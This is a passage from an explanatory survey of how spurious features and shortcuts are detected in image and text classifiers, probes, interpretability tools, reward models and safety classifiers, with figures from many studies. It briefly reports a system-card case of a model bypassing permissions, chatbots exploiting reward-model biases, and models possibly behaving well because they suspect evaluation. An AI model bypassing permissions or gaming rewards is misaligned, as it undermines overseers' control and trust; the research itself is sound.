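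When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. Unfortunately, they also did so for networks that ignored it. For the dog breeds, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled one that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical:

| Heatmap method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
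| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more clearly for the network that did not use it. The methods separated the networks better on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the reliant network and 0.46 for the normal one. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

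Someone who does not know about the tag may inspect only images without it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations then give no clear warning. For three of the four heatmap methods, the maps from reliant and normal networks were not very similar, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42. But this difference is of little use to someone who has only the reliant network, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations.

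Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Reliant, no warning | Normal, warning | Reliant, warning |
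|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rated the reliant classifier below the midpoint. The explanations helped somewhat without a warning, since people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the reliant classifier a point lower than the normal one, but a rating of 3 would not have kept it out of use.

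### Probes that detect the wrong thing

The concept scores came from TCAV, which first trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's activations. The probe's weights define a direction among the activations that is supposed to represent the concept. Researchers often take high probe accuracy as a sign that the direction is right, but a probe can use shortcuts too, because it is also a classifier.

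Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of objects on the activations of ResNet-50. To build a misaligned probe for "horse", they first trained an ordinary one and collected images without horses that it misclassified as horse images. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these images from other images without horses. Although none of the second probe's training images contained a horse, probes built this way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the intended object, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

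They take this as evidence that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Part of that similarity comes from the procedure, because the ordinary probe was used to select the other probe's training examples. Some of the mistaken images may also contain horse-like shapes, such as cows, and mistaking a cow for a horse would be less troubling than predicting a horse because of a pasture.

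Replacing the backgrounds of images is a more direct test. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used random backgrounds in the test images, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, while the accuracy of probes trained with object outlines fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Choosing probes by standard accuracy would therefore have favored the ones that relied more on backgrounds. The new backgrounds may have made all the images harder, but that would not explain why the ranking reversed.

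The problem is hardest to detect when the concept and another feature always occur together in the probe's training data, as in some tests of safety classifiers. Even a probe that detects the right concept shows only that the activations contain information about it, and the model may not use that information for its answer. TCAV addresses this by calculating whether moving the activations slightly in the concept's direction would raise the probability of a given label. Moving them in the "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time. However, the different types of probe gave strongly correlated TCAV scores even though some relied much more on backgrounds than others, so a plausible score does not confirm that the direction represents the intended concept.

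### Removing features and checking the result

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, go a step further by removing internal features and measuring how the classifier changes. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

activations = Σᵢ fᵢ × vᵢ + constant + error

Each vᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active. On any given input, fᵢ is zero for most directions. Marks and colleagues call these directions features, although they are internal to the model. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. The error term is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture.

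To find out which internal features matter for a prediction, they estimate the effect of switching each one off:

effect of i = m(x, with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x)

where *m* is a measure of the model's output, such as the log probability of an answer. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they approximate the effect by adding up gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. This is less likely to be misled by a locally flat function than a single gradient.

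Their method for removing shortcuts, called SHIFT, has a person read through the influential features and switch off those that should not matter to the task. They tested it on short biographies, using a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Of the 67 features that the method identified, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

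| Classifier | Right about profession | Prediction matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

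A prediction "matches gender" if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. Because the four groups are equal in size, the accuracy on female professors and male nurses equals the first column minus the second, plus 50 points. This accuracy rose from 24.5% to 84.5% when the features were turned off, without any new labeled examples.

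Switching off the 55 features changed the predictions, and results on the balanced test data showed that this removed most of the dependence on gender. Reading the features alone could not have supported that causal claim. The experiment doesn't show that the researchers described each feature correctly, because they switched all 55 off together. They also knew that they had made gender the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't test whether someone would recognize an unexpected shortcut, which Adebayo and colleagues tried to test. The method also provides no readable description of the error term, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

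### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation of an answer should help someone predict how the answer would change if the input changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to tools that read activations. The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship program, and all four of its authors had helped develop at least one of the tools.

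CHIVE is a system that finds odd behavior in a language model and investigates it by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

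Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change how often Gemma behaved in a certain way. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. Another AI model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

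- an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature

The scores below are AUCs for telling true claims from false ones:

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
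| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. The result held for a second target model, for different numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 had worked overnight on improving the prompts.

The tools' output did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting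 stopped the behavior. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but both were already visible in the conversation. The predictor needed information on whether that part of the prompt caused the behavior. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made this causal link explicit for only 3 of 479 true claims.

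The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In those tests, a tool can succeed by finding a concept that appears in the activations but not in the conversation. In ordinary behavior, the cause is often visible in the conversation, along with many other possible causes.

The study has important limits. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviors with a fairly concrete cause that a prompt edit could isolate, and the tools may be more useful for other behaviors. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edit. The researchers also did not let the tools change activations, because that would come close to running the experiment itself, so the result is not evidence against methods like SHIFT, which do change them.

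They also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations, even on kinds of prompts not covered in training. This skill seems to come from the training examples rather than any special access to what goes on inside the model. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on claims about the other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident claims about specific edits and were often wrong about the effects.

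### Claims that need an intervention

A reader can check some claims about an answer without an intervention, such as whether a quoted sentence supports a label. Showing that activations contain information about a concept takes somewhat more evidence, because the probe has to work on examples where the concept appears without the features that usually accompany it, or those features appear without the concept.

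A claim that a feature influenced the answer implies that the answer could have changed if the feature had. Such claims are sometimes only implicit, as in examples that Karvonen and colleagues discuss from Anthropic's *system cards*, its reports about new models. In one, Anthropic wrote that a model viewed its bypassing of permissions "as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if it means that the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise. They recommend checking such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, and treating the output of tools that only read activations as suggestive evidence until then.

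The claim that a feature had no influence is harder to support. Small changes to a feature can miss a dependence that appears only with larger ones, and removing one cue may have no effect when another is sufficient, as with the cow photographed beside both grass and a fence. Claims about what an internal feature represents need a further check. If switching off a "gender" feature changes a classifier's predictions, the feature influences them, but the name is justified only if the changes depend on gender rather than on something that usually accompanies it.

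For some of the most important questions, it is unclear what to change to test whether a feature drove the answer. Adding a hospital tag to an X-ray is easy, but testing whether a model behaved well because it represented the situation as a likely evaluation would require changing that representation while keeping everything else the same.

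## How are reward models and safety classifiers tested for spurious features?

A *reward model* reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have picked the better one, then use its scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

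P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A reward model classifies pairs of answers, so it can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. If longer answers tend to be preferred because they contain more correct information, the model may learn to reward length itself.

A shortcut in a reward model does more damage than one in an ordinary classifier, because a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores learns to produce whatever raises them. A cow classifier that relies on pasture also makes mistakes, but they don't make misleading photographs more common. Training usually also penalizes the chatbot for departing from its original behavior, with strength β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the best chatbot under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that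 they add up to 1. Suppose that 1% of the original answers to a question contain a bulleted list, that a list adds 0.5 to the score whatever else the answer contains, and that β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a list by e⁵, or about 148, and lists appear in 60% of answers.

Something similar happened to ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally given higher scores to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The mentions also spread to other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered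 creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't by itself show whether a reward model favors length, because long answers may also be more accurate or better formatted. An alternative is to lengthen an answer and compare the scores of the two versions, but language models that edit text often make other changes too, such as correcting typos without being asked.

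Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting each answer twice. A language model first changes the attribute of interest, then changes it back. RATE compares the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original, so a correction that appears in both versions cancels. If Re(y, w) is answer y rewritten to have attribute value w, the estimated effect of the attribute for an answer that starts with it is

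effect = score of Re(Re(y, 0), 1) − score of Re(y, 0)

If an answer starts without the feature being tested, RATE rewrites it to add the feature, then rewrites that version to remove the feature again. The estimated effect is the first rewrite's score minus the second's. RATE averages these differences over all the answers.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Two of their examples show how the calculation works:

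| Review | Original score | First letter changed | Changed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the originals puts the vowel's effect at −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, averaging −1.0. The first rewrite had also corrected the typos, so this estimate includes their effect. RATE gives 0 and −0.1, averaging −0.05. Over the whole collection, the first two estimates became more negative as the researchers added typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

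The errors cancel on average if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length, since a rewriter asked for a longer answer may add facts, while one asked for a shorter answer has to remove something. Some attributes also don't fit every text. When the rewriter had to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound positive and then negative again, it produced a question about whether the user wanted them "frustratingly square".

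RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did on several leading reward models of the time, which suggests that much of the reported "length bias" came from how researchers measured it. One of the models had been built to correct biases in another, including length bias. Its estimates also suggest that this correction achieved less than it seemed to and might have made the model penalize complex answers. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

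### What reward models favor

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewrite procedure to test for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They made 100 pairs of answers for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same preference dataset.

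The reward models disagreed with the majority of the three judges in 39.4% of cases. Random choices would disagree about half the time, and even a good model would sometimes disagree, because three judges are a noisy standard. But for jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%, worse than chance. The models preferred the wordier answer in 60.1% of pairs, which fits Reber and colleagues' finding that length has a smaller effect than simple comparisons imply. They preferred the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, and the disagreement was only about 15%. A reward model's strong preference for a feature therefore does not by itself show that the preference is wrong.

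The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, the people who labeled the data chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference. *UNMASK* also found suspicious patterns in preference data but did not test whether a reward model used them.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to contain more of an unwanted feature, then trained the models with these versions still labeled as rejected. Overall disagreement with human judgments fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training against both features moved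 the models further from human judgments.

Newer reward models still have such problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found biases in five high-quality models involving length, flattery, overconfidence, the writing styles of particular AI models, and the position of answers.

Correcting a reward model for one feature can also shift the problem to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot on a reward model's scores, in some runs subtracting a length penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Without the penalty, training did not change the chatbot's expressed confidence or accuracy. With the penalty, its answers became shorter, as intended, but it sounded more confident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Part of the rise in confidence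 may be a direct effect of brevity, since a short answer has less room for doubts. Still, the correction would have looked successful in a test that measured only length.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed collection of answers can reliably separate a successful correction to a reward model from one that shifts the problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The trained chatbot may write answers unlike any in the collection. They therefore recommend optimizing at least two chatbots against the corrected reward model, then measuring several features of the chatbots' answers as well as whether the answers are correct. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to show success.

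### When two features always occur together

Safety classifiers flag lying, sabotage or other unwanted behavior in what another model writes. Real examples can be scarce, and the available ones may share some other feature. If a chatbot flatters only users who seek reassurance, a classifier trained on its conversations might learn to detect those users and miss flattery of anyone else.

A 2026 experiment measured which of two features a classifier learns when they coincide perfectly in its training data. In one case, the training passages were Spanish computer code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled Y. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned to recognize Spanish would label the Spanish prose X, and one that had learned to recognize code would label the English code X.

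The experiment covered 37 features, including language, emotional tone, hedging, lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and the presence of a random string of characters. An AI model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each one had the intended features. The features formed 663 usable pairs, and the researcher trained classifiers on both possible combinations of each pair, such as Spanish code against English prose and Spanish prose against English code. The main tests used the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The researcher either fine-tuned it, adjusting all its weights to give the right label, or left it unchanged and trained a probe on its activations. Probes can learn whatever accompanies a concept, as the horse probes did, and the experiment measured which features are most likely to be learned when two features predict the label equally well.

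The margin of victory is the average log-odds, over the two kinds of test passage, that the classifier follows feature A and not feature B. Each feature also gets a strength *s*, chosen so that

margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like ratings in chess. If Spanish beats code by 6 and code beats sycophancy by 4, Spanish should beat sycophancy by about 10. To check the ratings, the researcher calculated them without one pair and used them to predict that pair's result, then repeated this for the other pairs:

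| | Fine-tuning | Probe on averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly for a pair left out | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average shift when the losing feature becomes more intense | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Effect of naming the intended feature in the prompt | Usually moves toward it | Almost none |

The strongest features included language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the emotional training passages were false and the unemotional ones were true. The classifier then labelled an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that "Emperor Neptune VII" had installed the engines that cause the tides. It grouped this passage with the unemotional, true ones at odds of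 about 270 to 1.

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that switching feature A on adds a vector **a** to a passage's average activations and switching on B adds **b**. The two training classes then differ by **a** + **b**, and a simple probe scores passages along that direction. A passage with A but not B lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

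(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) ÷ 2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²) ÷ 2

The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more. Writing a passage in Spanish changes almost every word, while a lie can look much like a true statement. The experiment's measurements fit this explanation well for probes but much less well for fine-tuning.

Naming a feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to judge how many specific figures a passage contained, usually made fine-tuned classifiers rely on that feature more, although some of the strongest features became weaker when named. Naming hardly changed the probes that averaged activations over the passage. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety features, harmful advice most of all, and naming worked even for lying.

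Another remedy is to add one of the missing combinations to the training data, such as English code labeled as code. The classifier then got the remaining combination right in 69% of pairs. The remedy generally failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger, and most of those failures involved safety features such as lying. In a smaller test with 21 features, reward models followed the same ranking when answer quality coincided with a stylistic feature.

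The researcher expressed considerable doubt about the details. AI systems did most of the work, nobody reviewed the code closely, and the researcher only spot-checked the generated passages, which were the biggest concern. The researcher estimates a chance of around 80% that the overall account is correct, but thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong. The results also include exceptions. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs with nearly equal features, the classifier gave almost every passage the same label. The ranking also became less reliable when six features coincided, and real data may contain many more.

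### Training on ties

Adding a missing combination requires knowing which feature to separate from the intended one. *Tie training* is meant to weaken spurious features without requiring anyone to identify them. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways to the training data, and choose the winner of each pair at random.

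Suppose, for example, that the more accurate answer wins 80% of ordinary pairs and the longer answer wins 85%, independently of each other. If each feature is coded as +1 when it favors the first answer and −1 when it favors the second, the weights that best predict the winner are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for accuracy and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for length. The model therefore picks the longer answer whenever the two features favor different answers. More pairs from the same source would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

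Now suppose a quarter of the training pairs are ties, in which the two answers are equally accurate but differ in length. The labels on ties are random, so a confident prediction based on length increases the training loss more when it is wrong than it reduces the loss when it is right. The best weights become about 1.21 for accuracy and 1.02 for length, so accuracy now decides every ordinary pair. The model is right on 80% of ordinary pairs instead of 85%. But if shorter answers start to win 85% of the time, it stays at 80%, while the original model would fall to 15%.

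In an experiment with artificial features and a small neural network, Moya and colleagues found that accuracy was about 25% when they reversed the spurious correlation. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was relying on the spurious features. Increasing the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose to about 70% in the larger training sets, with no loss on data like the training set.

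They also trained a small Llama model to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating were among the features that determined the better hotel, while building age and lobby size only went along with it:

| Test pairs | Ordinary pairs only | With ties added |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Correlation removed | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

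Unlike in the length example, accuracy on familiar data did not fall, probably because the relevant features in the hotel descriptions nearly determined the right answer. Extra data alone does not explain the gain, because adding the same number of ties with less contrast in the spurious features raised accuracy on the reversed test to only about 77%.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that ties are more effective when the model scores their two answers very differently. If the model already scores both answers equally, training on the tie changes nothing. If the scores differ by *m*, training pushes them together with a strength proportional to tanh(*m*/2), so a difference of 4 gives nearly ten times the push of a difference of 0.2. Training on the 500 ties with the largest differences gave 92.1% accuracy on a reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6% for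 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two answers was always correct, but it usually contained more emojis than the other answer in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

These tests used a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers controlled the spurious features, so they could reliably make ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. With ordinary preference data, someone has to judge that two answers are equally good, and spurious features can affect that judgment too. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter supposed that people can judge only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. One of the method's developers agreed that ties could not take a model beyond that standard, though they could still make it rely less on what looks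 good at a glance.

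## Who decides which features are the right ones?

Like tie training, every score described so far depends on someone's judgment about which feature is spurious, which region is core, or which edits change the correct label.

The same feature can also be right for one label and wrong for another. The crowdworkers who sorted ImageNet features for Singla and colleagues judged a feature that responds to mountains to be core for the labels "volcano", "valley" and "mountains", but spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski". By those judgments, the mountain in a photograph of an ibex on a ridge is core for the label "mountains" and spurious for "Alpine ibex".

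These judgments followed the rule that a core feature is part of the object. The rule works for a marmot but less well for a matchstick. It classes the flame as spurious because the flame is not part of the stick, yet a bright flame can hide the stick completely and leave nothing else to recognize it by. Singla and colleagues accept that spurious features are sometimes useful, and their training method lets a model use the whole image when nobody has marked a core region.

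The available labels also affect which features count as right. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, discuss an ImageNet photograph, labeled "tench", of a person proudly holding up a fish. ImageNet has labels for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler", so the person counts as irrelevant, even though the photographer probably considered the person part of the subject.

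### Four definitions and one sentence

Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that machine-learning researchers rarely discuss causation directly. Instead, these researchers object to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, fail on new data, would not be used by a person, or cause harm when used.

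Objecting that a feature is irrelevant mostly restates the question, because someone still has to define the task. The other three objections and the statistical definition lead to different conclusions about a simple case. Suppose a program flags toxic comments, and someone posts "My brother is gay." The word "gay" predicts toxicity in the training data because abusive comments often mention minority groups.

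| A feature is spurious if... | Applied to "gay" in this comment | Spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| changing it would not change the correct label | "My brother is tall" is just as harmless | Yes |
| its link with the label fails in other settings | Abuse mentions minority groups in many settings | No |
| people would not use it for this task | A careful reader would not, but a prejudiced one might | Depends on the people |
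| using it does harm | The program would remove harmless comments by or about gay people | Yes |

Bell and Wang describe the link between abuse and mentions of minority groups as true and stable. They also cite a study in which toxicity detectors often gave high scores to neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian". A developer who cared only about stability would have no reason to correct those scores.

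The first verdict assumes that the label comes from someone who reads the comment, and it can differ from sentence to sentence. In "Gay people are not welcome here", replacing "gay" with "rude" removes most of the hatred, so the word helps determine the correct label, and no list of forbidden words could capture both cases.

All four definitions have problems in other cases. The brightness of the night reliably predicts the height of the tides because both depend on the phase of the moon, but neither causes the other. Stability has to be defined for particular settings, because no correlation holds in every conceivable one. A program that screened résumés exactly as human recruiters do would copy their prejudices, and developers of medical software often want it to do better than doctors. Harm can be just as hard to judge. An image generator that shows mostly men when asked for a CEO matches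 the present facts about large American companies but also reinforces a stereotype.

The definitions agree in many well-known cases, which may be why so many papers never choose between them. For example, the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token does not cause pneumonia, its position may mean nothing at another hospital, no radiologist would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

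### Is every single word spurious?

Language researchers have argued about a much stricter definition. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in tasks that require understanding language, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a *competency problem* if no feature on its own gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means

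P( y, given xᵢ ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

Even the word "amazing" should not by itself predict a positive review, because a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. A competent reader works out the opinion from how the words combine.

Real data almost never meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues show how easily people break it. Suppose half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but someone collecting reviews discards a share *r* of the negative ones containing that word. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive then becomes 1 ÷ (2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* is one half. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to one half and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

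Their test for such imbalances compares *p*, the observed share of a label among *n* uses of a word, with the share *p*₀ expected without any link:

z = (p − p₀) ÷ √( p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n )

They applied it to SNLI, which has three labels and about 28,000 different words, and used a strict threshold because they were testing so many words. At that threshold, the test flags a word that appears 100 times if it has the same label about 57% of the time, but a word that appears 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore flags very common words such as "for", "to" and "there".

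To test whether models learn these slight imbalances, Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words on their own. The model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words most strongly linked to that label than for weakly linked ones. But the model had no other information, so this does not show that the word would outweigh the rest of a full sentence.

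Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar. Every sentence has three parts: a food, a verb phrase and a description, as in "The pizza was not too greasy." Only the verb phrase and the description determine whether the opinion is positive. Suppose that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, and that writers use "was not" in a tenth of sentences of each kind. The grammar then gives these results:

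| Part of the sentence | Share positive | Share positive in perfectly balanced data | Would changing it reverse the opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pizza" | 80% | 50% | No |
| "was not" | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| "delicious" | 90% | 50% | Yes |

The strict definition treats "the pizza" and "delicious" as equally suspect, since both predict the label. But reviewers could easily dislike pizza, whereas they are unlikely to use "delicious" as an insult. The definition also does not flag "was not", although it reverses the meaning of the sentence. For none of the three parts to predict the label, writers would have to use negation half the time, with "The sushi was not disappointing" as common as "The sushi was delicious." Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is worth removing when a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the label. Only "the pizza" meets both conditions.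 Finding such words takes knowledge of the language and the task, because correlations alone cannot show whether changing a word would change the label.

Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. But they want data that test whether a machine understands language. A balanced test set suits that purpose because a program that merely counts positive words would fail on it. This does not imply that a classifier should ignore "amazing" in ordinary reviews.

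*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature that researchers had called spurious. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to the label, because replacing "Spielberg" leaves the opinion unchanged. The word "not" can be needed to determine the label. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise saying that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, but with "not" blanked out, readers can't tell what the label should be. The director's name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, while "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient.

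Counterfactual invariance is the right requirement for the name, but a classifier that always gave the same answer with "not" removed would be ignoring a word it needs. Testing whether a classifier predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears requires keeping the word and changing the rest of the sentence. UNMASK instead rephrases the sentence to remove the negation without changing the correct label. The distinction also matters in training, where Joshi and colleagues found that erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

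Changing the rest of the sentence brings in new difficulties, which can dominate the result. Joshi and colleagues tested two models on pairs where the sentences share most of their words but the hypothesis does not follow:

| Model | Pairs from HANS | Pairs from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

The same model can appear heavily dependent on word overlap when tested on HANS but nearly free of it when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS uses constructions, such as the passive, that are rare in MNLI, so some failures may come from unfamiliar grammar. The MNLI scores could also be misleadingly high, since a model may get many of the MNLI pairs right by checking for negation, which McCoy and colleagues noticed was a clue to the label in the training data.

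Even a word that plainly expresses an opinion can look spurious in a causal test. Deleting "excellent" from "This movie is excellent and marvelous" leaves the sentence positive because "marvelous" remains. In *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in reviews of Kindle books. A positive word had an average effect of 0.547 on the label when the other positive and negative words were equal in number, but only 0.239 when the other positive words outnumbered the negative ones by three.

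One proposal is to use necessity and sufficiency instead of the average effect. Suppose that, among reviews with plenty of other praise, 90% of those without "excellent" are positive and 99% of those with it are. The effect is only 9 points, but adding the word would turn 90% of the negative reviews without it positive, so its sufficiency is 90%. This calculation assumes that a word never pushes the label in opposite directions in different sentences, which is reasonable for "excellent" but false for "not", the word that caused much of the argument.

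### Can a tester edit someone's race?

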